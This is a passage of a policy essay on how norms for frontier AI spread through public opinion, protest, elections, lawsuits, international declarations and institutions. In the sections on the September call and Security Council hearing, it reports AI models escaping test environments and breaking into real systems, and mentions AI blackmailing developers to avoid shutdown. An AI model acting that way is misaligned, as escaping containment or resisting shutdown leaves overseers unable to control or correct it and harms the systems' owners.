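A norm depends on what people expect others to approve of, as well as on the private opinions that polls record. If most people worry about AI but assume that they are in a minority, their views will have little effect until they find out how many others agree, as in Kuran's account of hidden preferences.

Researchers have tested this on other topics. In a 2020 study, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Eighty-seven percent said yes, but nearly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others had said the same. The researchers told half of the men the true figure, then offered all of them a free job-matching service for their wives. Among the men who had learned the figure, 32 percent signed up,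 compared with 23 percent of the rest. Some months later, 16 percent of the first group's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the second group's.

People also underestimate how many others support action on climate change. Peter Andre and other economists surveyed people in 125 countries and reported in 2024 that 69 percent would give 1 percent of their income each month to fight global warming. On average, respondents thought 43 percent of their compatriots would. In the United States, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found in 2022 that 66 to 80 percent of people supported major climate policies, but Americans guessed that 37 to 43 percent did.

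If supporters really are a minority, campaigners can still report that their number is growing. In a study published in 2017, Sparkman and Gregory Walton tested this on customers queueing at a university café. One message said that 30 percent of Americans try to eat less meat, and another said that 30 percent had started to do so in the past five years. Of the customers who read the second message, 34 percent ordered a meatless lunch, twice the share among those who read the first. The effect may be fragile, because Zakaria Aldoh, Paul Sparks and Peter Harris found in a 2021 study that similar messages did not make people keener to eat less meat.

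Campaigners' claims about public opinion also have to be true. In Pew's American surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025. By 2025, campaigners could no longer accurately say that concern was growing.

Comparable measurements of what people believe others think about AI are hard to find. One of the closest is *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' spring survey of senior congressional staff, in which 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues. The staff were roughly right about how AI would rank, but the question did not cover what they thought voters wanted done about it.

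A pollster could run the missing study cheaply by asking people whether developers should have to prove a model safe before release, and then asking them to guess how many others said yes. Without it, nobody knows whether publicising the polls would help campaigners, since people may already realise that most others are worried. Researchers would also need to put both questions to AI companies' staff and leaders, because the public may expect restraint while the industry does not.

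### What protest has achieved

Protests against AI companies have been small. In June 2025 about sixty people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing proper details of the safety tests. Two months later, sixty British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter organised by PauseAI, the group behind the protest. By Jurkovich's standard this is evidence of a norm, because people blamed a particular company for failing to do a particular thing.

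Older movements against other technologies were much larger. In 2023 a researcher who had joined several AI protests looked at six technologies that protesters had tried to restrain, and estimated how much protest had contributed to each outcome. The estimates include these:

| Outcome | Effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Europe's informal moratorium on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
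| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

CFCs are chemicals that damage the ozone layer and were once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Each figure is the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. An effect of 30 points could mean that protest raised the probability from 10 to 40 percent, or from 60 to 90 percent.

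The researcher spent between two and five hours on most cases, weighed protest against the other likely causes, and chose a range by judgement. For CFCs, the other causes were strong. Scientists advising American agencies pressed for a strict treaty, and the chemical company DuPont came to expect profits from selling substitutes. For German nuclear power, the Fukushima accident of 2011 set off mass protests just as Chancellor Merkel faced a threat from the Green party in state elections. Genetically modified crops had caused no disaster, but public opinion turned within about three years, helped by unrelated alarms such as mad cow disease. Protesters against the crops talked more about injustice and corporate power than about risk.

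These numbers are one researcher's considered guesses, although the original calls the ranges confidence intervals, a term that normally describes sampling error. Nobody else rated the cases independently. The researcher looked for technologies that protest might have helped to restrain, so the list cannot show how often protest fails. The order of the cases is more believable than the figures because it fits the documented history, in which protest mattered more to European policy on genetically modified crops than to the ozone treaty.

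Some studies of protest use a better method. The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, and because rain falls regardless of local politics, comparing wet and dry places was almost like running an experiment. In the 2010 elections, Republicans did better in places where the rallies had been dry, and members of Congress from those places voted more conservatively. This is good evidence that turnout at protests can change elections and policy, though it covers only one movement, which already had a major party on its side.

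Protest has also been better at keeping a technology out of a place than at ending its use everywhere. Europe grows about 0.05 percent of the world's genetically modified crops, while farmers in the Americas plant them on a huge scale. Germany closed its nuclear reactors, but France kept its own. A protest movement that drove frontier AI out of one country might only move it to another. A movement's success also doesn't show that the protesters were right, since most scientists consider the approved modified crops safe to eat.

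### The midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November, voters decided 41 local contests on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Republican and Democratic areas took similar positions. Because a ballot measure covers a single subject, voters don't have to weigh it against other concerns, such as the price of groceries.

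Democrats who took hard-line positions against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, the new governor had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and the new senator, James Talarico, wanted to end the sales tax exemption for data centres (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

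*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Polls on voters' priorities give reason to doubt this. In July, 42 percent of voters told Pew they saw their vote as a vote against Trump, and Democrats would probably have done well even if data centres had not been an issue.

The same doubt applies to the AI industry's defeats. Super PACs, which may spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million of AI money on races for 68 congressional seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The larger of the two networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs the other, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

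Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, though White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the figure nearer $4.1 million. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". However, most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, so the results are weak evidence of which view of regulation voters preferred.

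The New York primary in June isolated the effect of AI policy better, since all the candidates were Democrats. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but opponents of regulation in the industry gained little because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

The most important effect of the elections may be on what politicians believe about voters. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed tactics when they faced a backlash from both parties. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

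None of this gives much direct support to the four candidate norms. Voters objected to electricity bills, water use and the loss of control over their communities. Turning away a data centre does not require anyone to test a model, and the developer can build elsewhere. If enough counties refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive for all developers, including those that take the most care. Campaigners for testing would have to link their demand to these local concerns, as earlier campaigners linked new norms to old ones.

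### Lawsuits

Courts can act without majority public support. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. This use of the leaders' own words resembles the self-entrapment that Risse, Ropp and Sikkink saw in governments.

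The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Since 2004 a private party suing under California's unfair competition law has had to show that it lost money or property, and judges are wary of deciding the future of an industry. Courts have ruled both ways in climate cases. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least a quarter from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In the United States, an appeals court dismissed a similar case brought by young people in 2020, holding that the remedy was a matter for elected politicians.

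Suits over harm that has already happened have a better record. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, which introduced parental controls the next month. The tobacco industry's 1998 settlement with 46 American states cost it more than $200 billion, and lawsuits of that period forced it to release millions of internal documents. But smokers had been dying for decades by then. In the *Newsweek* discussion that Mills reported, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with an existential risk.

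### Customers and recruits

Customers can punish a company faster than a court can. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to a contract with the Pentagon hours after the government broke with Anthropic over limits on military use. Users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon announced changes to the contract meant to rule out domestic surveillance. The boycott seems to have influenced how OpenAI let others use its models, but it did not press companies to slow development, because most of the customers who left moved to another frontier developer.

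The British campaign against CFCs had an easier task because shoppers could buy a different spray can. A customer who wants to avoid frontier AI altogether has to give up something useful, and many people who worry about AI still use it for work or study.

Recruits are harder to replace than customers, and campaigners often hope that public disapproval will make recruits avoid AI companies, but there is little evidence on whether it does. The best-known case involved existing employees. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025.

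## How norms on frontier AI spread between states

Voters, customers and staff mostly influence companies in their own country, but a frontier model can do harm in any country. Governments have tried to deal with this by agreeing on common texts. The most important are the declarations of four AI summits between 2023 and 2026, a call by national leaders in September 2026, and a declaration that states and companies signed together that November.

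### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed its declaration along with the European Union. As Computer Weekly reported, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and of unintended problems in controlling them. They said developers had a strong responsibility to test such models, but set no standard for the tests.

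Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further in Seoul in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* quotes their criteria for judging a model's risk, including its capabilities, safeguards and foreseeable misuse, but says the statement lacked specificity. The ministers also promised to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe and to have proposals ready for the next summit. One danger they described was a model that evades human oversight. China took part in the meeting but did not sign.

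The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, set no thresholds. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that barely covered severe risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security.

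At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, almost 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because its measures were voluntary.

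### The break-ins and the September call

The escape of two OpenAI models in July 2026 brought severe risks back onto the agenda, and other companies soon reported similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

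Officials soon cited these cases. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". He asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Türk's description comes closer to a workable limit than anything in the four summit texts, because investigators can establish whether a model has escaped.

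On 21 September, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, a scientific panel that the Assembly had set up warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a response by the head of the Future of Life Institute, links this warning to the Hugging Face break-in. The same day Norway and Finland published the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its introduction mentions AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The leaders who signed made three requests:

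- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

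President Trump rejected the whole approach the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States would not accept any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). In his farewell address, Secretary-General António Guterres instead proposed a multilateral framework with independent oversight, comparing AI to nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals accepted that they had to manage a shared danger (정, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 2026). President Macron of France proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build open-source frontier models, so that nobody would have to depend on the great powers.

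On 23 September the Security Council heard from three company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings at the meeting that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control. By Aguirre's account, the three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents. The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member state, but the United States can veto its resolutions.

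### States and companies sign together

Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. The meeting produced a joint declaration by governments and AI companies, whereas governments signed the mine ban treaty without the manufacturers.

The list of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in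 the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, but the Canadian version omits verification. The omission may reflect last-minute bargaining or a clerical error. None of the versions describes how verification would work.

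CeSIA, the group behind the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration lacked teeth. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

### What the texts ask for

None of the six texts prohibits superintelligence. They can be compared on the other three candidate norms.

| Text | Outside testing | Incident reporting | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Developers should test; no standard | General transparency | Nothing |
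| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Shared criteria for assessing risk | No duty to report | Promise to define risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary industry measures | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| September call, 2026 | Mandatory before release, with enough access for evaluators | Governments share reports of serious incidents | States meet when a model crosses a threshold |
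| Paris, November 2026 | Independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Common classification, early warnings, protected channels for whistleblowers | Developers must be able to shut models down |

The testing norm became much more specific in September, then weakened somewhat in November. The September signatories called for mandatory testing. In November the developers agreed only to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to change nothing. Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories made a stronger promise to comply strictly, with independent evaluation, with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this has no effect in countries without such standards. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results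 in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare companies.

Incident reporting has advanced the most steadily. By November the signatories had named the kinds of event they cared about, including serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". An AI escape that hurts nobody would count as a precursor signal, although it may fall outside the definition in California's law. But the agreement doesn't yet require anyone to report these events. The signatories only recognised the value of sharing such information and agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

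The Seoul ministers wanted to decide how much risk would be too much. The November declaration instead requires developers to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. A company with a reliable off-switch meets this requirement even if it never uses the switch. The ability to stop is still worth having, since a company can't follow a rule about stopping without it, but the signatories left open when a company must stop.

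The closest the leaders came to prohibiting superintelligence was to state in the September call that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. A government could accept that and still let a company build superintelligence if the company promised to control it. Macron's plan for jointly built frontier models would increase the number of developers a prohibition had to cover. Trump may also have made a prohibition harder to word, because he wants American government documents to call AI "super intelligence". If that usage spread, a ban on superintelligence would seem to apply to every chatbot.

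### Counting the endorsements

Finnemore and Sikkink's tentative rule puts the tipping point at about one-third of states. The United Nations has 193 members, so one-third is 65.

| Text | Endorsing states | Share of UN members | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 15% | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 14% | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | 31% | Refused | Signed |
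| New Delhi, 2026 | Almost 90, including some organisations | Up to 46% | Signed | Signed |
| September call, at launch | 20 | 10% | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris, November 2026 | 9 | 5% | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Only the New Delhi declaration has passed the one-third tipping point, and it calls for almost no action on frontier AI. Counting endorsements of all AI declarations would therefore suggest that a cascade has begun, but the texts that contain the candidate norms are still far from that point. Some of the differences in endorsement have other causes, since Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley and the November declaration is less than a month old.

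Sources differ on how many countries backed the September call. Aguirre credits it to 22 countries, but a press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland and the president of the European Commission. A day later the list had grown to 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On 28 September, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute put the total at more than 27 heads of state and government. France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone signed the November declaration but were not on the original list. If none of them had since joined the call, about thirty states would now have endorsed at least one of the two texts. That is roughly 16 percent of UN members, or half of what the rule requires.

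A signature on such a text is also a weaker act than those Finnemore and Sikkink counted, which in the case of suffrage were changes to a country's laws. A leader can sign a declaration without asking parliament, and the next government can ignore it. Some governments state that their agreements are not legally binding, as Britain and Norway did when they agreed on 12 November to share methods for testing AI. Their statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law" (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

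For most signatories, the norm in the September call would also restrict companies based elsewhere. Of the twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by the end of 2025, only two, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, are headquartered in a country that signed the call at launch. Iceland and Moldova, for example, gave up nothing by asking for mandatory tests in California. The landmine treaty required more of small states, because many of those that signed it had to destroy their own mines.

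Counting states with binding rules instead gives a similar total of 28, or 15 percent. The EU's AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also puts safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The EU made one decision for all its members, though, so in a threshold model it looks more like a single large adopter. Eight of the twenty countries behind the September call were EU members that already had these rules.

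Endorsements may still help a norm to spread. Like the poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, the September call could show governments that others are ready to move. This would help only governments that want to legislate but fear acting alone, and the American government has given other reasons for its reluctance.

### Are the United States and China critical states?

The landmine ban could achieve much of its purpose without the United States, since other countries could clear their own fields. Countries can't protect themselves from a dangerous American AI model in this way, because its effects can reach them over the internet.

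The concentration of the industry sharpens the contrast. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in a sample of large AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. If we weight each state by its share, as in the weighted version of Granovetter's model, the number of states that have adopted a norm becomes almost meaningless.

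| Who adopts the norm | Share of UN members | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Every state except the United States and China | 99% | 10% |
| Every state except the United States | Over 99% | 25% |
| The United States alone | 0.5% | 75% |
| The United States and China | 1% | 90% |

The sample covers only part of the world's capacity, and companies can build data centres abroad, so the weights are rough. Even large errors would not change the order of the rows.

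Whether the two countries are critical still depends on the norm. Other states can do a good deal about testing, because they can refuse to let companies sell untested models on their territory. Aguirre wants governments to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, and the EU already has the legal means to do something similar. A company that wants European customers therefore has a reason to test, whatever the US government's position. But this pressure does not apply to models that a company uses only internally, or to open-weight models that anyone can download. Other states also have limited power over incident reporting. A country whose companies suffer a break-in can demand an explanation, but only the country where the model was running can force the developer to open its records.

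The United States is critical to the norm on stopping because only the government of the country where a company trains its models can order the company to stop. China matters mainly for how long a halt can last. Its best models are some months behind the leading American ones, so American companies could halt alone for months without losing their lead, but not for years. A prohibition on superintelligence would need both countries because it would have to last until somebody had proved superintelligence safe.

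Countries in the chip supply chain may offer one way around them. The Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the November declaration, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and other countries supply memory and manufacturing. Türk's appeal to these countries suggests that they could use their position to insist on red lines. But the United States has been organising the same countries for a different purpose, through its Pax Silica initiative, launched in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* lists Australia, Finland and Norway among the initiative's fourteen members, and all three endorsed the September call. They are unlikely to cut off supplies to American companies while they depend on the United States for their security.

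### What Washington and Beijing have said

In a September speech setting out the American position, Trump said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua. He promised that the United States would lead in AI "safely and responsibly" and that its Department of Justice would watch for problems. By then the government had used export controls to delay one model, and it has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by the end of December. So it accepts a version of the testing norm at home but rejects any foreign role in enforcing it.

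Unlike Clinton on landmines in 1997, Trump offered no regret and claimed no exception, because he denied that states should have an international rule at all. By the reasoning that Finnemore and Sikkink applied to Clinton, Trump's speech is poor evidence that the United States feels bound by an international norm on frontier AI. Bessent's presence at the November meeting suggests a little interest, but nobody who attended had to sign.

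China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China also requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, although it largely covers political content. But China did not sign the September call or the November declaration, both of which ask for independent evaluators.

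It is hard to know how much China's support for oversight means. A government can safely endorse an agreement that it expects its rival to block, and as long as the United States refuses, China will not have to say whether it would admit foreign inspectors. But China signed the Bletchley declaration when the United States did, and in 2024 the two countries agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in New York a few days after his speech. If each government will move only when the other does, an agreement between the two would do more than dozens of further signatures.

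Britain hopes to bring the United States and China together in the G20, a group of large economies that includes both. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the group, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that London plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. But the G20 works by consensus, the same rule that allowed Russia to weaken the mandate on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Any text that both Washington and Beijing accept may look like the one from New Delhi.

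### Institutions that could carry the norms

The Red Cross serves as a carrier institution for the Geneva Conventions, as the OPCW does for the ban on chemical weapons. An equivalent for frontier AI would need a mandate to set or apply a standard, access to the models, and the power to check whether companies had told the truth.

| Institution | Mandate | Access to models | Power to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
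| Network of AI safety institutes | Develop and compare methods of testing | Through its members, mostly by agreement with companies | None of its own |
| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence and report to governments | No right of access | None |
| Standards bodies | Write voluntary technical standards | None; private auditors visit companies that want a certificate | Auditors can refuse the certificate |
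| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act on general-purpose models | Can demand information and evaluate models | Can lead to fines, but only for models on the European market |
| Proposed international institution | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Undecided | Undecided |

The network of institutes has the most useful expertise. Governments set it up in 2024 to connect the bodies that test frontier models for them, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, no longer includes the word "safety". The November signatories want it to help make test methods and results comparable across regions. The United States belongs to it despite Trump's speech, because comparing methods commits nobody to a rule, but China is not a member. Agreements such as the one between Britain and Norway spread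 the institutes' methods to countries without frontier developers, much as the Red Cross taught its rules to armies. The institutes still see most models only because companies let them, so a company that objected to a harsh finding could withdraw access.

The scientific panel has the broadest support. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and Sweden Abroad's *Joint Nordic Statement* (2025) records that the Nordic countries fully backed it from the start of negotiations. The General Assembly created it in 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel may not prescribe policy and covers only non-military AI. It can still influence states, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did when its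 first report, in 1990, helped prepare the 1992 climate convention. But the AI panel depends on what companies publish about models it can't examine, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

One advantage of standards bodies is that American and Chinese experts already work together in them. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It covers how an organisation runs its AI work, so a company can hold the certificate and still release a dangerous model. World trade rules encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, so a voluntary standard can become part of law. But standards take years to write, and models change within months.

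The institution that the September call proposed is the only candidate that might verify compliance in every country, but the signatories committed only to exploring the idea. Such a body can start small, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did in 1957, more than ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its inspectors most of their current work. But the United States and the Soviet Union both supported that agency, and no comparable agreement exists on AI. A body without the two leading AI countries could study models on sale in its members' markets, but it could not inspect the data centres where companies train them.

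### Do repeated declarations weaken the norms?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi objects that repeated declarations without enforcement weaken norms, because governments and companies learn each time that such promises have no consequences. He had earlier criticised "ethics shopping", in which organisations choose from a growing stock of ethical principles those that justify what they already do. Governments can now choose among international declarations in the same way. The United States signed in New Delhi but refused to sign in Paris, and China has preferred the texts with no outside evaluators.

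The record of the summits partly supports him. In Seoul, 27 governments promised proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit, but that summit's statement contained none, and hardly anyone blamed them. Similarly, in 1970 the UN General Assembly set a target for rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of their national income on foreign aid. They have reaffirmed it for more than fifty years, but only a handful meet it.

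But the promise that AI companies made at the same meeting in Seoul did have consequences. Protesters and British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking it. Both promises were voluntary, but each company was responsible for a visible act by a set date, while the 27 governments were jointly responsible for a proposal. This suggests that vagueness weakens a norm more than lack of enforcement does, as one would expect from Jurkovich's definition.

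Voluntary commitments have also become law, sometimes very quickly. In the mid-1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on how states should report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. In April 1986 the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and the Soviet Union said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Because governments already had the guidelines to work from, they were able to turn them into a binding convention on early notification by the end of September, and it took effect a month later.

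The example fits incident reporting best. All states, including the Soviet Union, stood to gain from early warning of an accident elsewhere, and a duty to report did not require anyone to close a reactor. Governments that want a similar convention for AI can build on the text of the November declaration, but they still have to decide which incidents count, how soon a state must report them and to whom. If a much worse break-in happened before then, they would have to negotiate those details during the emergency.

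There is no comparable draft for the norm on stopping. After a disaster, leaders who wanted to order a halt would have the November signatories' promise of a way to shut models down, but no agreement on the level of danger at which a company must use it.
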